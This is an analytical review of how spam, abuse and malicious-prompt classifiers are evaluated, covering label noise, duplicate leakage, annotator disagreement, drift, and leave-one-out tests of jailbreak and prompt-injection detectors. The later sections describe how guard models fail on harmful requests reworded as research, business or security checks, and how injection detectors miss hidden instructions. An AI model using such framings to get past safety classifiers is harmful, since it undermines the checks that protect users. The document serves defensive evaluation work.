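Ranking filters is easier than measuring their error rates. A tester can compare two filters by looking only at the messages where they disagree. The better filter should match the labels more often, as long as the labels are right on more than half of those messages and their errors don't favour one filter. Cormack and Kołcz compared 17 filters in all 136 pairs this way. Depending on the set of labels, the two filters differed significantly in 82% to 90% of the pairs, and no two sets of labels gave significantly conflicting rankings.

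### Using filters to correct the labels

Cormack and Kołcz also combined the filters to produce better reference labels:

1. They ran the 17 filters over the messages in order, with one volunteer vote per message as the training label.
2. They converted each filter's score for a message into log-odds, the logarithm of the number of spam messages scoring no higher divided by the number of ham messages scoring no lower.
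3. A logistic regression, which they updated as the messages went by, combined the log-odds into one score.
4. They set the threshold so that the false positive and false negative rates were equal, and used the resulting verdicts as the new labels.

An email provider could do this with private messages, because nobody has to read them. The error rates below use thresholds that make false positives and false negatives equally frequent.

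| Filter | Error on volunteer labels | Error on TREC labels | Error on fused labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, loose fit | 6.76% | 1.82% | 0.85% |
| Bogofilter | 7.35% | 2.88% | 2.01% |
| Naive Bayes | 8.64% | 4.62% | 3.60% |
| Support vector machine, close fit | 9.71% | 5.99% | 5.37% |

The two support vector machines differ only in how closely they fit their training labels, including the wrong ones. On the volunteer labels, the closer-fitting machine appears to make 1.4 times as many errors as the other. On the fused labels, it makes 6.3 times as many.

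The choice of labels also changed the ranking by AUC. The loosely fitted machine tied for eighth on the TREC labels and came first on the fused ones. A likely reason is that confidence on mislabelled messages lowers AUC. If a spam message has a ham label and the filter rightly gives it a very high score, nearly every comparison between it and another spam message counts as an error.

Lower error rates alone don't prove that the fused labels are better, because measured error would also fall if the fused labels repeated mistakes that the filters shared. All 17 filters relied on the text of the message, so one disguise could fool most of them and make the fused label wrong. Cormack and Kołcz acknowledge this risk of "group think".

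On disputed messages, the fused labels were clearly more accurate than the best single filter when measured against the TREC labels. Measured against the volunteers' second votes, that filter was more accurate than the TREC labels themselves. But it had been trained on volunteer votes, and the volunteers called about 60% of the messages spam, compared with about 57% in the TREC labels. The filter may have scored higher partly because it had learned the volunteers' broader idea of spam.

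The method had a similar effect on 198,574 messages from a 2008 filtering contest, which their recipients had labelled. Bogofilter's average error fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, but there was no second set of labels to check the result against.

### Copies in both the training set and the test set

Unlike wrong labels, which usually make a good filter look worse, repeated texts tend to make it look better. A random split can put copies of one message in both the training set and the test set, and the classifier can then get the test copy right because it memorized the training copy. If a message occurs k times and a fifth of the data goes into the test set, a test copy has at least one copy in training with probability 1 − 0.2^(k−1), which is 80% for a message that occurs twice and over 99% for one that occurs four times.

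Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of test texts that have copies in the training set and on 90% of new ones. If 40% of the test texts have copies, its measured accuracy is 0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 90% = 93.6%. Its measured error rate is therefore 6.4%, although its error rate on new texts is 10%.

*Data duplication* (Kołcz, Chowdhury and Alspector, 2003) looked for duplicates in three months of mail from volunteers at the internet provider AOL. It recorded which words from a list of 5,000 informative ones appeared in each message, and treated messages in the same class with identical sets of words as duplicates. Removing the extra copies cut the spam from 28,442 messages to 17,609 (38%) and the legitimate mail from 29,683 to 25,751 (13%). The method can merge messages that differ only in rarer words, and it can miss copies because spammers randomise their messages to defeat such matching.

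Kołcz and colleagues recommend counting each distinct message once in a test, even though a filter arguably deserves more credit for stopping a mailing that goes to a million people. They argue that the number of copies in an old sample may not match the number in future mail, and that any kind of message might become the next mass mailing.

The SMS Spam Collection has repeats too. In a widely used copy with 5,572 messages, 403 exactly match an earlier one, including 94 of the 747 spam messages. The collection's compilers reported that combining older collections had created no near-duplicates, but this doesn't exclude repeats within each source. *On Detecting Messaging Abuse in Short Text Messages* (2014) counts fewer than 2,500 distinct messages across the public SMS datasets of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the more than 5,000 distinct messages in this collection alone, unless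 the paper counted much looser matches as duplicates. The paper's own, larger dataset contains a source shortcut, because its compilers had 300,000 spam texts but only 100,000 legitimate ones and added 200,000 tweets to the legitimate class to make the numbers equal.

Newer SMS datasets often include messages from older ones. According to *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), the Mendeley dataset shares 4,753 messages with the SMS Spam Collection, or 85% of that collection. A classifier trained on one and tested on the other is therefore tested mostly on messages that were in its training data.

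*An Empirical Analysis of SMS Scam Detection Systems* (2022) describes a dataset of more than 47,000 hand-labelled messages, merged from several collections with exact duplicates removed. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) uses a later version with about 67,000 messages and a test set of 10,000 drawn at random. Removing exact duplicates leaves messages from the same campaign that differ only in a link or a name, and a random draw can put these in both the training and test sets. The later version also includes spam that a program called SpamHunter gathered from complaints on Twitter. *Clues in Tweets* (2022), which introduced SpamHunter, estimates that about 5% of the program's output is not spam. Unless someone corrected those labels, a perfect filter would appear to miss about 5% of the spam from that source.

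### How much the copies change the scores

*Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (Mu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of duplicates in 20 social media datasets, five of them for offensive language. Datasets built by keyword search usually had the most duplicates. Mu and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset, then removed every training text that was a near-copy of a test text and retrained the classifier. They scored it by F1, which combines precision with the share of each class the classifier finds.

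| Dataset | Near-copies and exact copies | F1 with copies | F1 without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 21% | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Founta | 18% | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| OLID | 18% | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| HatEval 2019 | 9% | 78.2 | 80.2 |
| TBO | 1% | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Twitter 16 (rumours) | 10% | 62.6 | 43.0 |

(For Founta, the printed count and percentage disagree; the table uses the percentage.)

None of the changes for offensive language was statistically significant. Copies add little to a score if the classifier would have classified those texts correctly anyway, as it might with tweets that contain obvious slurs. The drop on Twitter 16 was large, but the dataset has only 818 posts, and at most 156 of them can belong to a group of near-copies. Removing texts also left the classifier with less training data, which may explain part of the drop.

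Mu and colleagues also report that removing duplicates changed the ranking of models on 17 of 19 datasets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the five models were snapshots from one training run. On HatEval 2019 their scores spanned less than one point, so small random changes could reorder them.

Some identical tweets in the same data have different labels, which is a more serious problem. One tweet about Donald Trump appears with both "neutral" and "against" labels, so a classifier that reads only the text must get one of the two wrong.

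*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) uses a better test of the effect, on classifiers that inspect programs converted into images. It compares a trained model's accuracy on test images with and without near-copies in the training set, so the amount of training data stays the same. Accuracy was 5.3 to 10.5 points lower without near-copies on the four datasets with substantial overlap, and did not change measurably on the two with little or none. On those four datasets, a method that looks up the most similar training image lost 17 to 34 points. Text filters that rely on close matches to known spam might also lose more than other filters.

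### Disagreement about what counts as abuse

Two people may label a comment differently even if both read it carefully and apply their own standards consistently. Relabelling can correct errors caused by inattention or a misread rule, but it can't resolve disagreements about what is offensive.

Agreement figures show how common such conflicts are. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Wulczyn and colleagues reported 0.45 for personal attacks on Wikipedia. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross and colleagues, 2016) reported values between 0.18 and 0.29 for German tweets about refugees, and giving annotators a definition of hate speech didn't improve agreement. Davidson and colleagues reported 92% agreement for their tweets, but that figure isn't corrected for chance. More than three quarters of those tweets were labelled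 "offensive", so two people labelling at random in the same proportions would agree more than 60% of the time.

Longer instructions can increase agreement between annotators. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger and colleagues (2022) asked one group to judge posts by their own beliefs and another to follow detailed rules. Agreement on a similar scale was about 0.2 in the first group and nearly 0.8 in the second. The second group was applying a view set by the rules, so the higher figure doesn't show whether users would share that view. A platform that enforces a written policy can reasonably treat departures from it as errors, but there is no such standard when annotators are asked whether a comment is "toxic".

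Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, tried to separate annotators' inconsistency from real differences of opinion. They estimated the answer each annotator would settle on if asked repeatedly, and scored classifiers against those answers instead of the majority vote. On a comment-toxicity task, AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73. If six of ten people consistently consider a comment toxic, even a classifier that predicts the majority label disagrees with the other four.

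Labels also depend on who assigns them. Sap and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found that people with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. A filter that catches such posts could therefore get a different score on the same posts if different people labelled them.

### A few authors behind most of the hate speech

The Waseem dataset in the table above contains about 16,900 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. They searched Twitter for terms that included slurs and the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted abuse. The 1,972 tweets they labelled racist came from nine users.

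Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that one user wrote about 99% of the racist tweets and two others wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can therefore do well by learning the usual subjects and phrases of three people. The search terms also narrowed the topics. Words such as "football" and "commentator" were among the strongest signs of abuse because many of the sexist tweets were about women in sport. Such a classifier could miss abuse on other subjects even if the abuser made no attempt to disguise it.

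Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection Is Not as Easy as You May Think*, re-examined two systems with F1 scores above 90 on this dataset. One research team had copied examples of the rarer classes to balance the data before splitting it, which put identical tweets in the training and test sets. The other had used the whole dataset, including the test tweets, to learn its representation of words. Both scores fell when Arango and colleagues corrected these mistakes, and fell much further when they kept each user's tweets on one side of the split. They then built a more varied dataset with at most 250 tweets per user. The cap limits the influence of prolific users but can't add the kinds of abuse that the original search missed.

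### When a language model audits the corpus

Reading tens of thousands of emails is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models to inspect them. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 2 and other models to detect phishing, then used the best one to audit its own datasets.

They first counted emails on which the model confidently disagreed with the label. It flagged 19 of 3,002 SpamAssassin messages (under 1%), 5,777 of 33,107 in Enron-Spam (17%) and 4,038 of 18,634 in a newer phishing collection (22%). By hand, Bobe and colleagues found some real errors, including a classic Nigerian money-transfer scam labelled as legitimate. But they warn that the flags are only potential mislabels, and there are good reasons to doubt most of them:

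- By their account, the flagged emails were ones the model called spam and the dataset called legitimate. For Enron-Spam that would be about a third of all the ham. Cormack and Lynam found about 5% spam when they sorted a different selection of Enron mail.
- They describe the newer collection as consisting entirely of phishing, so it shouldn't contain thousands of emails labelled legitimate.
- The model agreed with the labels on 91% of held-out emails from the three corpora combined. It is hard to see how it could confidently disagree with 18% of a similar mixture that included its own training data.

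In a second audit, Bobe and colleagues asked the model to look for hidden text meant to manipulate a language model. It flagged 38 of 601 SpamAssassin emails (6%), 242 of 6,622 from Enron (4%) and 265 of 3,727 from the phishing collection (7%). They read the flagged Enron emails and found that many were forwarded jokes and chain letters with lines such as "forward this to 10 friends". The Enron flags were almost certainly false alarms, because nobody in 2001 was writing emails to deceive language models.

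Bobe and colleagues call this text "naturally occurring" adversarial noise and suggest that their models learned misleading patterns from it. That may be true, but the audit doesn't test it. An auditing model that wrongly flags 4% of ordinary emails would also flag 4% of a corpus with no deceptive text. To estimate the real share, people would have to read a random sample of both flagged and unflagged emails without knowing which ones the model flagged, then correct for its false alarms and misses. Comparing models trained with and without the flagged emails would show whether those emails do harm.

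### Whether a model has already read the test

A filter built on a language model may also have an advantage because the underlying model was already trained on the test emails. Such models learn from huge collections of web text, and the Enron and SpamAssassin mail has been online for more than twenty years. Checking the filter's own training set would not reveal this overlap. Training and validation texts commonly overlap even within a single web collection. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that 4.6% of the validation texts in C4, a large web collection, and 14.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles, had near-copies in the same collection's training data.

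Many developers don't publish their training data, so researchers have devised statistical tests that use a model's behaviour to infer whether it was trained on a particular dataset. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such tests on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. In a trial with equal numbers of seen and unseen datasets, a test that always returned "unseen" would score 50%.

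LLM Dataset Inference tests whether a model was trained on a set of texts by checking whether it predicts them better than comparable texts it has never seen. The test worked well when both sets came from the same source. But its results wrongly indicated that OLMo 2, whose training data is public, had trained on parts of two question-answering benchmarks. This was probably because the unseen texts differed from the benchmark texts in style or difficulty.

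Post-Hoc Dataset Inference avoids the need for unseen texts by generating artificial ones. When the generator had only 2,000 documents per dataset to learn from, a simple classifier could tell its output from real text with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, and this difference hid any sign of memorisation. When Zarzecki and colleagues used artificial texts from a generator trained on far more data, correct results rose from 12 of 32 to 23 of 32, but most benchmarks are too small to train such a generator.

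The third test, CoDeC, gives a model a sample from a dataset and measures whether this makes another text from the same dataset easier to predict. The sample should help less if the model has memorised the dataset than if the dataset is unfamiliar. CoDeC could broadly separate training sources from unrelated benchmarks, but it gave nearly the same score to the training and test portions of a single dataset. It therefore can't show whether a model was trained on the test texts.

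Zarzecki and colleagues didn't study spam or toxicity datasets, but the same obstacles would arise with them. For example, to use LLM Dataset Inference on the Enron corpus, a tester would need similar Enron mail that has never been public. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that published records of training data remain the most reliable evidence, with statistical tests as a supplement. If a developer won't provide those records, a tester can still collect messages written after the model's training ended.

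## Tests on data from another source or a later date

A random split gives a classifier an advantage that a filter in use doesn't have, because the test texts come from the same collections and the same period as the training texts. A tester can remove the shared source by keeping an entire collection out of training, and the shared period by training only on messages older than those in the test.

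### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A leave-one-dataset-out test has four steps:

1. Collect several datasets with labels for the same task.
2. Set one dataset aside and train a classifier on all the others.
3. Score the classifier on the dataset left out.
4. Repeat with a new classifier each time, until every dataset has served once as the test.

The classifier can't learn a source shortcut for a collection that is missing from its training data.

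Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this procedure to detectors of malicious prompts. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some of the malicious prompts are direct requests for harmful content. Others are jailbreaks, which use role play or similar tricks to get past a model's safety training. A third group consists of prompt injections, which are instructions meant to take over a model, often placed inside an email or document that it processes. A fourth consists of attempts to make a model reveal a password. The harmless texts come mainly from collections of ordinary instructions and from the Enron mail. Fomin merged two of the password datasets and held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn.

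As a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Fomin trained a logistic regression to classify the prompt from the activations at the end of the user's message. This kind of simple detector is called a linear probe.

The probe reached an AUC of 0.996 on activations from the model Llama-3.1-8B in ordinary cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. When it was tested on a dataset left out of training, its AUC fell to 0.912. These AUCs mean that a random malicious prompt scored below a random harmless one in about 0.4% of pairs in the first test and 8.8% in the second.

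| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, but the printed AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points. The cross-validation scores are almost identical and did not show that the Qwen probes would do much worse on an unfamiliar dataset.

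Part of the gap may come from how Fomin combined the scores. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so they have no individual AUC, and Fomin pooled the scores of all 17 classifiers to calculate one. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, comparisons between them lower the pooled AUC even if each ranks prompts well. The best threshold did vary widely between classifiers. That variation would also matter in practice, because an operator has to choose a threshold before texts from a new source arrive.

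Accuracy at a fixed threshold shows where the losses fell. Six datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison between training with and without the same source. (The two columns use different samples of each dataset.)

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy with it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
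| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

All the Enron texts count as harmless here, so the Enron row gives false positive rates, which were 0.8% in the ordinary test and 17.4% with the Enron mail left out of training. An operator who relied on the ordinary test would expect to flag about one business email in 125 but could end up flagging one in six. This is probably because most of the other emails in the training data contain prompt injections, so without the Enron mail, treating any email as suspicious works well in training. Leaving out a single-label dataset can therefore teach the classifier the opposite shortcut instead of just removing one, which makes the test harsher than an encounter with a merely unfamiliar source. But there was also a gap, averaging 12.5 points, on five datasets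 that each contain a real mixture of harmless and malicious prompts.

Results also depend on which similar datasets remain in training. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and the Llama probe detected 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when each was left out separately. When Fomin left out both, detection of harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%. Results also vary with the language model. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe detected 98.9% and the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

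Leaving out a dataset doesn't remove copies of its texts from the other datasets. Fomin found that 10.5% of the texts, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates across datasets, so the leave-one-out scores are probably slightly too high.

### Whether source shortcuts explain the gap

Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time on activations re-encoded by a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns them into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. On the raw activations used to get the AUC of 0.912, accuracy was 89.1%. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right 14% of the time.

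The probes could therefore have relied on the source of a prompt, but this doesn't prove that they did. Fomin looked for more direct evidence in the probe's weights for individual features. Let w be a feature's weight after training on all the datasets, and w₋ᵢ its weight after training without dataset i. The feature's retention is the smallest w₋ᵢ / w over all i. If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and 0.1 when one dataset is missing, its retention is at most 0.05, and nearly all of its weight depends on that dataset.

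Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had retention below one half for Llama and 22 for Gemma. The cutoff is arbitrary, and other reasonable choices give a Llama share from 14% to 56%. More importantly, removing the 14 features changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features could substitute for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

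Leaving out Mosscap also removes nearly all the examples of password extraction, so the probe is tested on an unfamiliar kind of attack as well as an unfamiliar source. This probably explains some of the result, but the test can't separate the two effects.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. None came close to closing the gap.

| Remedy | Change in overall leave-one-out performance |
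|---|---|
| Zero the 22 features with low retention (Gemma) | +0.7 points |
| Penalise the classifier if a second network can name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance harmless and malicious texts | 0.0 |
| Weight texts by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Weight texts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

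The last remedy, removing the directions that identify a dataset, raised detection by 21 points on LLMail, a set of email injections, and lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference (−0.02 points on average), so the directions that identify a dataset must also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious. Fomin tuned the remedies only moderately and leaves open whether better settings exist.

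Fomin states that the test does not measure robustness to adaptive attackers, and that a classifier with a small gap may still fail against an attack designed to evade it. A dataset left out of training is another fixed distribution, D′, and nobody wrote its texts in response to the classifier under test. If all the datasets were built by similar methods, the test can also underestimate the gap that ordinary distribution shift causes in use.

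### Guard models on public and newly written prompts

Someone testing a finished guard model can't leave a dataset out of its training, as the developer could, but can write new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The new prompts mostly presented a request as academic research, corporate business or a security check.

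Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it dropped from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. That is a drop of 57.2 percentage points, or 63% in relative terms. Young sometimes mislabels it as a drop of 57.2%.

The two sets also differ in their share of harmful prompts, which distorts the comparison. About 62% of the public prompts are harmful (800 of 1,300), compared with 93% of the new ones (135 of 145). A guard model that flagged nothing would be 38% accurate on the public set and 7% accurate on the new one, although it behaved the same way on both.

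Young's figures allow a fairer comparison. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It was right on 49 of the 145 new prompts, of which at most ten were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful ones. The other 718 to 728 were public. The table applies the same calculation to the nine models for which Young gives both scores. (Young's list of sources adds up to 100 more harmless prompts than the stated total, but the accuracy figures fit the total.)

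| Guard model | Accuracy, public to new | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% to 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% to 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% to 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% to 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% to 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
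| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% to 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% to 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% to 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% to 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B catches about a fifth of harmful prompts in both sets, so its reported fall of 26 points comes almost entirely from the change in the mix of prompts. For Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the larger Granite model, the mix explains very little, and detection of harmful prompts fell by 32 to 62 points.

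The size of this gap seems a poor basis for choosing a guard model, though Young recommends it and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best at generalising. The larger Granite model has a far bigger gap, but it caught about as many of the new harmful prompts and many more of the public ones. The smaller model correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and wrongly allowed 12.5%, which apparently leaves more than a third with no usable verdict. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

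Young suggests that the models with large gaps may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results don't prove this. The new prompts differ in style as well as age, and Young wrote them in ways expected to succeed. Some are also hard to call harmful. One example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guard model that allows it has arguably made the right decision. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, but the guard models may have been built with a different definition of harm.

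A cleaner test would add new prompts that imitate the content and style of the public ones. If a guard model did much worse on the new prompts than on the public ones, memorisation would be a good explanation. If it did equally well on both and failed only on the business requests, the change of style would be a better explanation.

Public datasets don't provide a stable baseline either. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard on 13 public datasets. Across the datasets, the model missed an average of 46% of the prompts it should have flagged, compared with 18% in Young's tests, even with the new prompts included. The 13 datasets contain many prompt injections and attempts to extract secrets, which a model built to detect harmful content may not treat as violations.

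### When a perfect score falls to zero

Differences in definition could also explain a more extreme result. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, compared their own small detector with several others, including protectai-v2, a published prompt-injection detector. Protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts they had generated with a language model and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They present this as evidence that the detector had memorised public attacks and couldn't generalise to newer ones.

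The 50 generated prompts include injections and jailbreaks, which protectai-v2 is meant to catch. The harmful half of the JailbreakBench set consists of direct requests, such as one for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. A request like this contains no hidden instructions and none meant to override earlier ones, so a prompt-injection detector that lets it through may be working as intended.

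Fomin tested the same detector on more kinds of prompt, and the results fit this explanation better than memorisation. It caught 100% of the attempts to extract a password, 73.6% of jailbreaks and 0.0% of plain harmful requests. The harmful requests included AdvBench, which had been public since 2023, so the detector is unlikely to have missed them because they were new. But it also caught only 8.0% of the injections hidden in emails, documents and tool outputs. These are closer to its stated purpose, so definition alone doesn't explain what it missed.

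The F1 of zero must come from a single threshold, at which the detector flagged no harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. It can't be the best F1 at any threshold, as Neves and colleagues describe it, because flagging every prompt in a set that is half harmful gives 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.667. The detector's AUC was 0.600, so its scores separated the classes slightly better than chance.

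GuardNet's F1 was 0.92 on the generated prompts, at the threshold that worked best on them, but 0.714 on JailbreakBench. The lower score is only a little better than flagging every prompt would give, and at the threshold that produced it, GuardNet flagged 53% of harmless prompts. Its AUC of 0.747 is better evidence that it separated the classes more successfully than protectai-v2 did.

Testing for memorisation would require collecting prompt injections from before and after the detector's release, matching them by type, and labelling both groups by the definition the detector was built for.

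### Testing in order of arrival

The organisers of the TREC spam track dealt with time by testing filters on messages in the order in which people received them. Cormack and Lynam, in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, describe the procedure, which repeats three steps for each message:

1. The filter receives the message and returns a verdict and a score.
2. The tester records both and then tells the filter the correct label.
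3. The filter updates itself before the next message arrives.

The filter classifies each message before training on it or on any later message. One study used this method on 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004, and found that filters based on message content could remove 98% of the spam while losing 0.1% of the legitimate mail.

A random split can train a filter on messages that arrived after the ones it is tested on. Suppose a spammer sends 50 similar messages over a week, and a filter needs three labelled examples to recognise them. Tested on them in order of arrival, the filter misses the first three, or 6%. In a random split with a fifth of the messages held out for testing, about 40 of the 50 go into training, and the filter catches all the rest. The random split therefore hides the errors made before anybody has identified a new campaign, which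 are the errors that matter most with such a campaign.

The chronological test also optimistically assumes that the recipient corrects every mistake accurately and at once. If the labels in the example arrived a week late, the filter would miss all 50 messages. Cormack and Lynam acknowledge that they idealised the recipient, and their software also allows tests with less reliable feedback.

### Filters trained on old mail

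In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* (2009), Martins da Cruz and Cormack measured how quickly training mail goes out of date. They trained versions of a filter on single months of progressively older mail and tested them all on the most recent month of a mailbox, so a rise in error could not come from a harder test set.

Martins da Cruz and Cormack tested a spam filter on two private mailboxes, one mostly in English and one in both English and French. In the English mailbox, a filter trained on the previous month ranked a random spam message below a random ham message in 0.02% of pairs. When the training mail was six or seven months older than the test mail, the rate was between 0.1% and 0.2%. In the bilingual mailbox, the rate rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% over ten months, well within the margin of error. These losses are small, but the mailboxes and the filter date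 from the 2000s, and the researchers warn against generalising from one type of classifier and two recipients.

More surprisingly, the filter did worse when trained on old ham and new spam than when both were old, even though half of its training data was newer. It caught nearly all the spam but flagged a rapidly growing share of the ham. Training on old spam and new ham had the opposite effect. The filter had learned to tell new messages from old ones, and because every test message was new, it tended to assign them to whichever class had the newer training data.

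To find the clues, they trained the same filter to separate recent messages from old ones and examined the features it used. Removing only the date lines did not measurably help. The filter also used the names and software versions of mail servers, daylight saving time, dates quoted in replies and timestamps in message IDs. Deleting the headers removed most of these clues but raised the error rate nearly tenfold. When they removed only the clues, the filter could be trained on mail of different ages without the earlier failure. In the English mailbox, training on old spam and new ham then worked almost as well as training on new mail of both kinds.

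In public corpora that pair old ham with newer spam, using message age to tell them apart usually raises a classifier's score, because the ham is older than the spam in both the training and test sets. Here the test messages all came from one month, so the same shortcut caused errors.

Some clues to a message's age are outside the headers and are harder to remove. In one run on the second mailbox, 26 of the 60 legitimate messages the filter flagged came from newsletters that the recipient had subscribed to in the month the training ham came from. These newsletters were unlike the rest of his legitimate mail. A tester who looked only at the total might have blamed spammers for the effect of these new subscriptions, even though the spam had not changed.

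### New topics and deliberate adaptation

Drift, a gradual change in the messages that a filter receives, can be irregular. In Fawcett's word counts, bank-transfer scams surged suddenly, while words such as "free" and "click" kept coming back through the year and "christmas" surged late in it. In April 2003, spammers heavily advertised playing cards with pictures of wanted Iraqi officials, but few of the words from that campaign still helped to identify spam by the time Fawcett wrote.

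Fawcett treats the arms race between spammers and filters as a separate cause of drift. Mail programs first blocked messages with the predictable subject lines of early spam, then those with telltale phrases in the body. When spammers began to break up words with insertions, developers removed the insertions before scanning and counted them as evidence of spam.

Drift caused by new topics gives every filter trained on last year's mail much the same difficulty, and retraining on recent examples usually solves it. Drift caused by spammers who test their drafts against a particular filter is concentrated where that filter makes mistakes, and the spammers can start again after the developer retrains it. Past drift is therefore a poor guide to future losses if the operator changes the filter or spammers gain a reason to attack it.

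Comparing a filter's score on old mail with its score on new mail can't distinguish the two. It doesn't even show whether the new spam is harder to detect or only unfamiliar. Training a second filter on the new mail can settle that much, as these invented miss rates illustrate:

| Training mail | Test mail | New spam is only unfamiliar | New spam is harder to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 2% | 2% |
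| Old | New | 8% | 8% |
| New | New | 2% | 7% |

Another comparison is needed to find out whether spammers caused the change. An operator could train two filters of different designs on the same old mail but use only one to block messages. If the active filter's performance declined much more than the unused one's, and the two had previously declined at a similar rate, deliberate adaptation by spammers would be the likely reason. The gap between the filters would underestimate the total adaptation, because a disguise aimed at one may also fool the other.

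Tests on later data also need to separate changes in spam volume from evasion. In the second of the 2009 mailboxes, daily spam dropped abruptly in late 2008 when McColo, a hosting company that spammers relied on, went offline. Such a drop can change a filter's precision overnight, even if no spammer rewrites a message.

A difference in scores between datasets of different ages can have even more causes. The three email collections in Bobe and colleagues' study span about twenty years, but the newest contains only phishing and the older two contain ordinary spam and ham. A difference in scores between them could come from age, source, subject or the mix of labels. The study's main comparison also changes the test data along with the training data. A version of Llama trained and tested on Enron had an F1 of 0.78, and one trained and tested on all three collections had 0.66. Bobe and colleagues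 interpret the lower score as a failure to learn from varied data, but the mixed test may be harder.

### Detecting drift without labels

All these tests require labels for the new messages, which an operator may not have for days or weeks. In the meantime, the operator can watch the filter's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. It measures the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions:

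D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

Here F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 5% of the reference scores and 35% of the recent scores are above 0.5, D is at least 0.30. The monitor raises an alarm when D passes a threshold. Leong set this threshold by running the monitor on streams of prompts in which nothing changed.

In 800 runs with four safety classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor raised a correct alarm 86.8% of the time, counting only runs in which a matching stream without the change triggered no alarm. With the window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. False alarms became 5.4 times as common when the ordinary traffic was more varied, unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic.

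These figures measure how well the monitor detects a change in scores. In most runs, the change replaced harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones, which would raise the scores of even a perfect classifier. Leong says the experiment did not measure how well the monitor detects falling accuracy. The monitor has a more basic weakness against evasion, because a message that evades a filter has by definition received a low score, so a wave of successful evasions can look much like a wave of harmless mail.

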